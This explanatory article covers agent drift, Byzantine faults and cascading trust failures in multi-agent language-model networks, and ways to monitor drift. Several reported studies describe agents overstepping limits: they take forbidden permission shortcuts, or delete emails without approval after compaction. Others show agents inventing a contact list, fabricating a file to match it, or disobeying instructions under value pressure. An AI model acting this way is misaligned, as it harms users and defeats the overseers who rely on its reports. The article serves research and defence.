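# Agent drift, Byzantine behaviour and cascading trust failures in multi-agent networks: concepts and mitigations

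## What are agent drift, Byzantine behaviour and cascading trust failure?

A multi-agent network is a group of programs, called agents, that work on a shared task by sending one another messages. Each agent takes in messages, decides what to do and acts. A language-model agent makes its decisions with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Organisations already use these agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents from different organisations to deal with each other increasingly often.

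A multi-agent network can fail even when every machine is running and every connection works. In agent drift, an agent slowly stops doing its assigned job. In Byzantine behaviour, an agent sends false messages, or different messages to different recipients. In a cascading trust failure, several agents act on bad output because they rely on its source, and then pass it on. Byzantine behaviour has had a formal theory since the early 1980s, but work on drift and cascades among language-model agents is only a few years old.

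### Seven agents and an invoice

Suppose a company uses seven language-model agents, A to G, to check supplier invoices. Each agent reads the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, decides "pay" or "hold", and sends its verdict to the other six. It then counts all seven verdicts and adopts the majority. The agents must all reach the same result because A releases the bank transfer, D updates the accounts and F writes to the supplier, each acting separately on its own count. The network's communication graph has one node for each agent and one edge for each pair that can exchange messages, so it has 7 nodes and 21 edges.

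Agent drift is the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its assigned goal, its role or its own earlier conduct, without anyone having ordered the change. For example, agent A is instructed to hold any invoice that exceeds its purchase order by more than 2%, and for some weeks it does. Staff then approve a series of small overcharges for good reasons, such as freight or rounding, and A's stored notes fill up with exceptions. By spring A passes overcharges of 3%, and by autumn 6%, though nobody has changed the instruction. Each decision looks much like the one before it, so an observer needs to compare A's behaviour with a record of its earlier conduct, called the baseline. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift so slow, spread across hundreds of interactions or more, that no single step looks abnormal.

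On a disputed invoice, A, B and C conclude "pay" while D, E and F conclude "hold". G has the deciding vote, and sends "pay" to A, B and C but "hold" to D, E and F. The first group counts four to three for payment and the second counts four to three against. A transfers the money, D books the invoice as unpaid, and F tells the supplier to wait. Sending conflicting messages to different recipients is called equivocation. A Byzantine agent may equivocate, lie, fall silent or deviate in any other way from the protocol, the common rules for sending, counting and deciding. The six agents other than G are honest agents, meaning that they follow the protocol. Honest agents can still be mistaken, and three of these six are, because only one verdict on the invoice is right.

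As an example of a cascade, suppose B has the best record and the other agents have come to rely on it. B misreads a delivery record and sends "pay" for goods that never arrived. C receives the message before finishing its own check and adopts the verdict. D sees two approvals and copies them, and E sees three and does the same. The vote goes four to three for payment, although three of the four approvals are copies and the three agents that read the delivery record correctly all voted to hold. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a paper on medical agents, similarly defines a cascade as when "one agent's error becomes another agent's trusted input".

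Distrust can spread as well. If the false payment is discovered, the remaining agents may start to ignore B, and then C, D and E because they voted with B. That leaves three trusted agents when a majority requires four, so payments stop. A cascading trust failure is a failure that spreads because agents rely on a source that no longer deserves their trust, or because distrust spreads until agents stop cooperating.

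A lopsided vote can occur without a cascade. Reid and colleagues distinguish cascading reliability failures, in which one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid input, from false consensus, which can arise without copying. Agents that share a model tend to share its blind spots, so seven separate checks can go wrong together. Hiding the other verdicts until every agent has voted would stop C from copying B, but it wouldn't correct a blind spot that all seven share.

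### Crash, omission and Byzantine faults

Research on distributed systems (computers that cooperate over a network) classifies faults by how much freedom they give the faulty component. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) lists four types of corruption: passive, crash, omission and Byzantine. A passively corrupted agent follows the protocol but leaks what it knows, while a crashed agent stops permanently. Gärtner's 1999 survey, *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, describes a milder variant of the crash fault, called fail-stop, in which neighbours can easily detect the crash.

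Omission faults are harder to notice, because the agent keeps running while some of its messages are lost. Decentralized Thoughts (2024), a research blog on distributed computing, distinguishes send omissions from receive omissions and specifies that the affected party is unaware of both. If E's "hold" never leaves E's machine, E carries on as though it had voted. Byzantine faults, the broadest category, allow any behaviour.

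*Failure modes in distributed systems* (Videla, 2013) orders failures as nested sets, with Byzantine failures as the broadest class, followed by late responses, omissions, crashes and fail-stop. A protocol that withstands Byzantine agents therefore also withstands crashed ones, but a protocol designed only for crashes may fail as soon as an agent equivocates. Drift has no class of its own in this hierarchy. A drifting agent answers on time and in the right format, so a check for missing messages doesn't detect it.

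A protocol must protect two properties, safety and liveness, which Gärtner explains with traffic lights. Safety means that a specific bad thing never happens, such as two lights at a crossing showing green at once. Liveness means that a good thing eventually happens, such as a waiting car getting its green light. For the invoices, safety requires that no two honest agents ever reach opposite decisions on the same invoice, and liveness requires that every invoice eventually gets a decision. G's equivocation broke safety, and the spread of distrust broke liveness. Neither property is worth much alone, since a network can satisfy safety by never deciding anything.

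Whether a protocol can deliver both depends on timing. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known limit. If the limit is one minute and E's verdict is still missing after a minute, the others can conclude that E is at fault. In an asynchronous network, messages can take arbitrarily long and agents can run at very different speeds. Gärtner considers this arguably the most realistic model for large networks. The others then can't tell whether a silent E has crashed or is waiting on a slow database. Many designers assume partial synchrony, in which delays are usually bounded but sometimes are not. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), the recurring aim there is a protocol that is always safe but guarantees progress only once messages arrive on time. During an outage, such a protocol would leave an invoice undecided rather than let the agents reach conflicting decisions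 about it.

### Behaviour, not motive

The theory of Byzantine behaviour began with hardware. In 1980, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that a processor that sends inconsistent information can defeat any ordinary three-processor scheme. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault. Two years later, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by the same researchers, introduced the word "Byzantine" and retold the problem as a story. Generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them try to prevent agreement. Lamport later explained that a story seemed the best way to draw attention to the problem.

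"Byzantine" describes what an agent's messages can look like to the others, whatever the cause. Despite its traitorous generals, the 1982 paper opens with malfunctioning computer components, and the term doesn't imply deliberate deception. A language-model agent can equivocate unintentionally. If G writes a separate message to each recipient, the model may produce "pay" in one and "hold" in the next.

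Whether a fault is malicious does matter when an engineer chooses a defence. Pease and colleagues consider attaching a code to each message so that a relay cannot alter the contents unnoticed. They observe that any code that suitably scrambles the data will protect against random errors, but that a code meant to withstand "malicious intelligence" must also be hard to forge, which makes it a problem for cryptography.

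*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) divides Byzantine language-model agents into faulty and adversarial ones. A faulty agent follows the protocol but produces wrong or noisy answers because of internal error, limited ability or uncertainty. An adversarial agent does not follow the protocol, and may send wrong answers or tell different neighbours different things. The paper counts every non-adversarial agent as honest, so a faulty agent is both honest and Byzantine.

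That is a wider use of the word than the original. In the 1982 story, a general who misjudges the enemy is still loyal, and the majority vote is meant to absorb the mistake. The difference matters because the classical theory, without digital signatures, guarantees agreement only if fewer than a third of the agents are Byzantine, so a group of seven can have at most two. Lee and colleagues ran their main tests on groups of seven, with four strong agents, two weaker ones that they class as faulty, and one adversary. They count three Byzantine agents, which puts the group outside the guarantee, but the older usage would count only the adversary and the guarantee would hold.

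Calling an agent faulty also assumes that the question it answered has a right answer. Lee and colleagues assume that every question has one, as a mathematics problem does. There is a right answer to whether goods arrived, but there may not be one to whether a late delivery justifies withholding part of the price. It is then hard to say which agent is at fault.

### How the failures connect

A drifted agent is faulty because its standard has slipped, even though it still sends, counts and decides by the rules. The other agents have no direct way of knowing this. When A approves an invoice with a 6% overcharge, D receives the same message whether A has drifted, misread the figures or come under an attacker's control. Lee and colleagues' model includes this ambiguity. They also call faulty agents "temporary" Byzantine agents, because further rounds of discussion may correct them. That term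 fits an arithmetic mistake better than drift, because A's leniency comes from its stored notes, which will still be there for the next invoice.

Agreement protocols do not detect drift either. Pease and colleagues require all honest processors to end up with the same list of everyone's values. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, provided that it is the same on every list. An agent that has grown lenient and sends "pay" to all six others meets this requirement. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from imposing a bad plan, but they declined to define a bad plan, calling the condition hard to formalise. The majority vote protects the company from A's leniency, but only while most of the other agents have not drifted the same way.

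Either kind of Byzantine agent can start a cascade. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) names both compromised agents and hallucinating agents, which make things up, as sources of errors that spread through a whole system when other agents use their output without checking it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, likewise treat accidental corruption and deliberate attack as two origins of error propagation. Drift can also spread between agents. In the stock-trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models largely kept to their goal under direct pressure, but often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

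A cascade can also end in drift, as it did in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents each spent more than eight hours searching over four days, while humans repeatedly told them that there was no list. Nobody attacked the system, and the mix of models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading. The incident shows that agents can trust a file as easily as they trust another agent, but a single case among 2025 models does not indicate how common such episodes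 are.

### A recent label with several meanings

The meaning of "agent drift" is much less settled than that of "Byzantine". Rath (2026) introduced the concept in *Agent Drift* in January 2026 to describe the progressive degradation of agents' behaviour, decision quality and coherence with one another over long interactions. Rath used each workflow's first 20 interactions as the baseline, and the results come from simulated workflows, not deployed systems. A narrower term, "goal drift", was already in use. *Inherited Goal Drift* credits Arike and colleagues (2025) with demonstrating it in agents under adversarial pressure.

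Later papers define drift differently. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Rath but attributes goal drift only to biases that build up in an agent's memory. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task, and gives the example of a verifier that accepts only answers beyond doubt. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) dates drift from the moment an agent begins to lose sight of its initial goal, and includes cases caused by a malicious instruction in a web page or email.

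These definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose an invoice agent has demanded an extra document before every approval since its first day. It is drifting by the subgoal definition, but a comparison with its baseline shows no change, because the baseline already contains the habit. An agent that steadily gets better at spotting fraud moves away from its baseline but closer to its goal. If an email with hidden text makes an agent approve everything from one supplier from then on, this counts as drift under a definition that includes injected instructions. If the term covers only gradual changes that nobody ordered, the agent is instead compromised, and the defences against Byzantine agents are the ones to try. A figure for how often agents drift therefore means little without the definition behind it.

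## Why do agents drift, and how far?

A language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay fixed while an agent works, but the context keeps changing. The context is everything the model reads before it produces an output: instructions, incoming messages, tool results and stored notes. The output depends on both the weights and the context, so an agent can drift without retraining, as invoice agent A did when its notes filled up with exceptions.

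Researchers have studied four kinds of drift. In goal drift, an agent stops pursuing its assigned objective. In problem drift, a group discussion strays from the question and the answers get worse. In role drift, an agent takes over another agent's job, such as when a checker starts to plan. In coordination drift, the agents' work no longer fits together, because they rely on outdated shared records or because a restriction gets lost when one agent hands a task to another. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives the example of a coding team in which an order not to delete anything outside one folder turns into "clean up irrelevant files".

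### Goal drift in simulated stock trading

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in a stock-trading simulation. Each agent managed a fictional firm's portfolio and had one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some shares suited the assigned goal and the rest suited the opposite one, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following. Over 30 rounds, each representing a quarter of a year, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal, but none contained an order to switch.

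The drift score compares such a run with an undisturbed one. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether this gap arose because the models preferred the environmental goal or because the messages in its favour were more persuasive. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. The high scores therefore apply to agents given the weaker prompt and constant arguments against their goal.

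In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit as a temporary means, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a set size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still returned to its original goal after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), with slight lapses in the hardest condition. The agents were worse at selling shares they no longer needed than at buying the right ones. Arike and colleagues caution that real agents are unlikely to face such an either-or choice, or such explicit and persistent pressure.

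### Long contexts and bad examples

One proposed cause of drift is that instructions lose influence as more text follows them. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of instructed chatbots talk to each other, and found that models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. They attribute this partly to attention decay. Attention is how a model weighs earlier text, and the opening instructions receive less of it as the conversation grows.

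However, length alone explains little of the drift in the trading simulation. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. In another variant, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift then rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The score can also overstate drift, because an agent that copied the random strings would make no trades and would count as fully drifted, whether or not it had lost sight of its goal.

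An agent can fail a long task without drifting, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, that probability falls below one half at step 69, although the model is as accurate at step 69 as it was at step 1. Its performance has drifted only if p falls during the task.

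Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models become less accurate when their chat history contains their own mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them at every turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They then altered the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, because of the length alone, and it fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but past mistakes did not affect recent "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Because the task was addition, the experiment shows that past errors can cause new ones, but not how much this contributes to goal drift.

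Shortening an agent's context can also lead it to break a user's instructions. When a conversation outgrows the available space, an agent system may replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. In one test in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent obeyed until compaction dropped that condition from its context, then deleted ten emails without approval. In one group of tests, at most 28.6% of such conditions survived compaction. This change is sudden, whereas drift is usually gradual, but an operator who never reads the summaries would have as little warning of it as of drift.

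*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that breakdowns in Vending-Bench showed no clear correlation with how full the agent's context window was. In this test, agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered.

### Taking over from a drifted agent

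By 2026, direct pressure had largely stopped causing drift in the trading simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the experiment with GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and the standard and thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these models drifted over 30 rounds of pressure to abandon profit, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted again.

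The newer models did much worse when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 kept to it consistently. In a longer test that combined a takeover with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. *Inherited Goal Drift* counts this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the entire budget, but these agents had not forgotten their goal, since they were still buying the right shares.

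Several details limit how far these results generalise. The takeover under pressure used a single drifted run by GPT-4o mini, and another run might have been easier or harder to recover from. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included shares already held. In a second simulation, agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue while messages urged them to go by medical need. After a takeover under pressure in that simulation, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. *Inherited Goal Drift* suggests that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than managing a portfolio.

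An agent's own record can have the same effect as another agent's. In a further test, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did the thinking version of Claude in most runs. In a network of agents, passing on the full history of a task can therefore pass on the drift too, even if the new agent has correct instructions.

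### Competing values and tempting shortcuts

Pressure works better when it appeals to something the model already favours. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages about being helpful or preventing harm moved their agents more than blunt demands did. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent did twelve programming tasks under an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code argued for the opposite.

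GPT-5 mini was told to skip a repeated security check to save time. It complied at first, but by the ninth task it was violating the instruction in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it kept following the instruction. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted towards weaker privacy, and stopped anonymising user data when comments described the full records as more useful. Much of this drift was towards safer code, which many users would welcome, but the agent was still disobeying its instructions. Saebo and colleagues point out that an attacker who can add comments to the code could exploit this tendency by inventing a security concern.

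Agents can also exceed their permissions without anyone arguing with them. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its permissions, and added a useful but forbidden shortcut to each. For example, an agent that has to draft an email might search a manager's mailbox for background. The most capable of the 13 models exceeded their permissions in 43% to 61% of runs, although for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task within permissions. The weakest models exceeded theirs less often, partly because they got less done.

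The researchers planted a temptation in every task, so these percentages do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Most of the violations consisted of collecting too much data early in a task. Drift usually means a gradual departure from earlier behaviour, so much of this "authorization drift" is not drift in the usual sense.

### When agents take on each other's roles

An agent can also abandon its role and mirror the agent it is talking to, which Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) call echoing. Their paper, *Echoing*, studied conversations between a customer's agent and a seller's agent, each with its own aims and private information. In one hotel booking, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel's and proposed a package itself, which the hotel's agent accepted.

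The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations about deals for hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, in 66 configurations that combined 22 customer models and settings with three sellers. Average rates of echoing ranged from about 5% to 70% across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on the type of deal, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. Size did not explain the difference, since Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, echoed in only 11.5%. Extra reasoning, which had protected models from their own arithmetic errors, had little effect on echoing. Reasoning models averaged 32.8% and the others 37.7%, though both averages depend heavily on which models the researchers chose.

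Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which fits the idea that roles weaken as a conversation grows. But in GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, the rare cases of echoing began around turn three or four. Most conversations also ended before the tenth turn, so the study provides little evidence about longer ones. In medical consultations, most models did not echo. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient keeps the agents in their roles.

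GPT-4o identified the echoing, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 91% of 150 conversations. The study covers only conversations that ended in a completed deal, about 93% of the total, so it cannot show whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fail. It does show that a completed deal does not prove that the agent represented its client.

*SPASM* (2026) proposes that a feedback loop causes echoing. If a customer's agent gives advice once, that message enters the seller's context and makes the mixed role look normal. The seller responds in kind, its reply enters the customer's context, and the two grow more alike with every turn. This would explain why echoing arises between agents that work well alone, but it remains a hypothesis.

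Larger teams show similar role confusion. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, tested teams of ten to twelve agents with jobs such as planning, retrieval and verification. With role prompts alone, the agents stayed within their roles in 64% to 73% of turns, and teams that mixed models from different companies did worse than teams built on a single model. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they can't be used to tell whether agents step outside their roles more often as a run goes on.

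Maliha and colleagues also found that agents that departed from their own role tended to move towards another agent's, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two measures. The measures may overlap by design, because in a team of ten the other nine roles cover so many activities that almost any departure from one role could look like a move towards another.

### Debates that go on too long

*Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often discussion between agents, which is meant to correct their mistakes, makes the answer worse. Three agents based on Llama-3.1-70B, each with a different expert persona, debated for seven rounds and voted on an answer after each round. The researchers scored every answer and counted any drop in score from one round to a later one as problem drift.

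Drift appeared in all ten tasks, affecting between 6.6% and 88.6% of debates depending on the task. The rate was lowest for yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning and highest for paraphrasing sentences. These two figures measure different things, because a paraphrase has a graded score, so slightly clumsier wording counts as drift, while a yes-or-no answer can only flip from right to wrong. Many debates never recovered their earlier quality. The share that did ranged from 8.5% in translation to 45.4% in ethics questions.

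Eight human experts then looked for causes in excerpts from 170 drifting debates. They found a lack of progress in 60 excerpts, poor feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43, with some excerpts showing more than one fault. In 29, they found none of the listed errors, although the score had fallen. In a typical pattern, agents that had already agreed kept proposing small changes until they damaged a good answer.

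The set-up encouraged this, because the agents first reached agreement within two rounds in 99% of cases but had to continue for all seven. They could see only the previous round and the answer it had produced, so repeated revision was enough to cause the decline without a growing context. Longer debate improved some answers, but on the multiple-choice tasks more debates got worse than got better. The study used only Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller Qwen2-7B, so rates for today's stronger models could be quite different.

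### Coordination drift and Rath's simulation

There is less direct evidence on coordination. In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) recorded 200 conversations among teams of ten agents, all running the small open model Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.5 labelled each of the 14,832 turns as coherent or drifted. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity at each turn with the patterns representing its task, its role and the current state of the shared work. The similarity was about 0.80 in coherent turns and fell to about 0.43 for all three in drifted turns. At least in this model, an agent that loses track of the team's latest decisions thus tends to lose track of its task and role too. The different kinds of drift may be less separate in practice than their names suggest.

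The most dramatic figures for whole teams are projections from a simulation by Rath. It covered 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance, with agents modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable workflows and 50.6% in drifted ones, a relative drop of 42%. The paper's observation periods of up to 18 months were also simulated. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and a different assumed rate of change would produce a different onset.

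Another weakness is that part of the reported difference between stable and drifted workflows comes from how Rath sorted them. Rath used the Agent Stability Index, a score that combines twelve measures of behaviour, including how often humans have to intervene and how often the agents agree. The paper reports that drifted workflows had about three times as many human interventions and almost six times as many conflicts between agents. Rath acknowledges that the causes of drift in the model remain partly speculative.

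Rath's three categories still help show what an operator should record. Semantic drift is a change in the content of an agent's work, as when a financial analyst's reports gradually shift from risks to opportunities. Coordination drift appears in the traffic between agents, as when a router sends more and more tasks to a few agents and leaves specialists idle. Behavioural drift is a new way of working, such as storing interim results in the chat history instead of the memory tool. The agent's answers may remain correct for a while, so checking only final answers would miss this change.

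In Rath's model, drift also speeds up. The stability score falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100, and by 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. *Drift No More?* (2025), which tested real models in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, found instead that their divergence from their goals levelled off. The plateau can still be far from the assigned goal, and the result does not rule out faster drift in teams of agents with lasting memory.

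It is also unclear whether time itself causes drift or whether agents drift because they spend longer under pressure. *MicroVerse* (2026), a long-running simulation in which agents rewrite descriptions of their own identity, could help separate these explanations by comparing agents with scarce and plentiful resources. As of August 2026, that comparison was still at the planning stage.

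## How can drift be detected and corrected?

An operator can measure drift against an agent's earlier behaviour or against its assigned goal, and the results can differ. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Qwen3-235B kept to its old goal after the system prompt changed, so a comparison with its earlier behaviour would show no drift even though it had failed to adopt the new goal. Operators therefore need both a record of earlier behaviour and some cases with known right answers.

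### What to record

Operators most often monitor drift by scoring a system's outputs, often with another language model as the judge, according to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026). For invoice agent A, this means scoring its verdicts. The company can also log which tools A calls, how long its messages are and how often staff overrule it. These records are easy to collect and don't require knowing the correct verdicts, but a change in them doesn't necessarily mean that A is performing worse.

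Fixed test cases give firmer evidence. The company could keep 200 old invoices with verified verdicts and, every week, give them to a copy of A that has A's current notes. Using a copy keeps the test invoices out of A's own memory.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) repeatedly asked a simulated network of five agents the same 50 questions. Forty questions had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed over time. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how far the replies had moved between two dates. Agents that never replaced a stored answer soon settled into fixed behaviour, but their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than guessing, because their stored answers went out of date.

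A language model's replies vary, so an operator may prefer to compare how often each kind of reply occurs. Suppose A used to pay 80% of invoices, hold 15% and refer 5% to staff, and now pays 88%, holds 9% and refers 3%. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares is half the sum of the differences, (8 + 6 + 2)/2 = 8 percentage points. *Drift No More?*, by Dongre and colleagues, uses a finer measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)). Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to each possible next token y, and p(y) is the probability from a reference model, GPT-4.1, that has the original goal in its context. D is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

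Neither distance shows whether a change is good or bad. A may be paying more invoices because it has become lenient or because suppliers are sending better ones.

### The cumulative-sum test

An alarm set for large jumps misses slow drift. The cumulative-sum test, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Page's work in 1954, adds up small excesses over the baseline instead:

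S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

In this formula, x(t) is the error rate in week t, m is the baseline error rate and k is an allowance for normal variation. S starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a run of good weeks from making S negative and delaying a later alarm.

Suppose A's baseline error rate is 4%, with k = 1 point and h = 5 points, and the error rate then rises by one point a week.

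| Week | Error rate x | x − m − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7% | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8% | 3 | 6 (alarm) |

A simple rule that raises an alarm above 10% would not trigger in any of the four weeks. If the rise continued at the same pace, the alarm would first go off in week seven.

The statistical software maker SigmaXL describes k as half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly, so k = 1 suits a rise of two points. The software company SAS says users can choose h and k together based on the average number of samples before an alarm. This number should be large when nothing has changed and small after a real shift. A higher h gives fewer false alarms but later detection. An operator can watch for changes in both directions by keeping two sums, as the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes.

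A given rate of false alarms sets a mathematical limit on how quickly any detector can react. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that Page's test approaches this limit as false alarms become rarer. The classical version of the test assumes knowledge of how the data behave before and after the change, which operators of language-model agents rarely have.

### Why a moving baseline hides slow drift

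The test fails if the company compares each week with the week before. The baseline m then becomes 4, 5, 6 and 7, so x − m − k is 1 − 1 = 0 every week, and S stays at zero however high the error rate climbs.

A longer comparison period helps only partly. If m is the average of the previous four weeks, the test detects a rise of one point a week. But if the rate rises by 0.4 points a week, the current rate is exactly one point above that average, so S again stays at zero. Over a year, the rate would rise by more than 20 points.

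Helm and colleagues prove more generally that, after a lasting shift, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate once the comparison period contains only new data. Monitors with fixed baselines have the opposite weakness. In the simulation, they repeatedly raised alarms about agents that were only learning from one another. The researchers conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every slow, harmful change.

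A company can reduce the problem by changing the baseline only when staff decide to, not on a schedule. If staff decide that A may accept freight surcharges of up to 3%, they should record the new rule and measure a new baseline from that day. A series of unrecorded exceptions would not change the baseline, so the alarm would prompt someone to ask whether they were intended.

### How much data an alarm needs

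Error rates also vary by chance. At 100 invoices a week and a true error rate of 4%, the weekly figure has a standard deviation of about two points, so a week at 6% is not unusual. With k = 1 and h = 5, the test would raise frequent false alarms. At about 400 invoices a week, the standard deviation is one point, and the same settings would raise far fewer.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gives a formula for the smallest change that n independent cases can reveal:

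δ ≥ (z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁)/√n

Here σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)), where p₀ is the rate before the change, and σ₁ is the same quantity for the rate after the change. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.84. By this formula, the company needs about 190 invoices to distinguish an error rate of 8% from 4%, but about 2,560 to distinguish 5% from 4%. Its 200 test invoices are therefore enough to detect a doubling of the error rate from 4%, but too few to detect a rise to 5%.

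Şenol tried the cumulative-sum test on 100-turn conversations in which Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B tracked budgets, stock and similar records. In 18 of each model's conversations, the questions became harder, either suddenly or gradually. The test detected the resulting drop in accuracy in time in only six of these conversations for Llama and one for Gemma. It could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A revised version, which used the first 30 turns as a fixed baseline, detected 14 of the drops for Llama and 15 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in three of Llama's 12 unchanged conversations.

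Combining evidence from several conversations makes smaller drops in accuracy detectable. In Şenol's simulations, one conversation was enough to reliably detect a drop of about 50 points, but detecting a 20-point drop took six conversations and a 10-point drop took 18. An operator with many copies of an agent can therefore detect a problem the copies share much sooner than a problem in just one of them.

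All these tests depend on knowing the right answers. Signals that don't require them can be misleading, as Şenol found when models kept their whole conversation history. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, even in conversations where the questions got no harder. But the similarity between GPT-4o mini's repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a score for logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has adopted a wrong figure can reason from it consistently, so a monitor that looks for erratic replies would miss the failure. Şenol did not test the strongest models available, and testing whether better ones fail in the same way would require harder questions.

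### Rath's Agent Stability Index

Rath sorts the twelve measures of the Agent Stability Index into four groups.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, similarity of reasoning steps, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of use, settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages per handover, adherence to roles |
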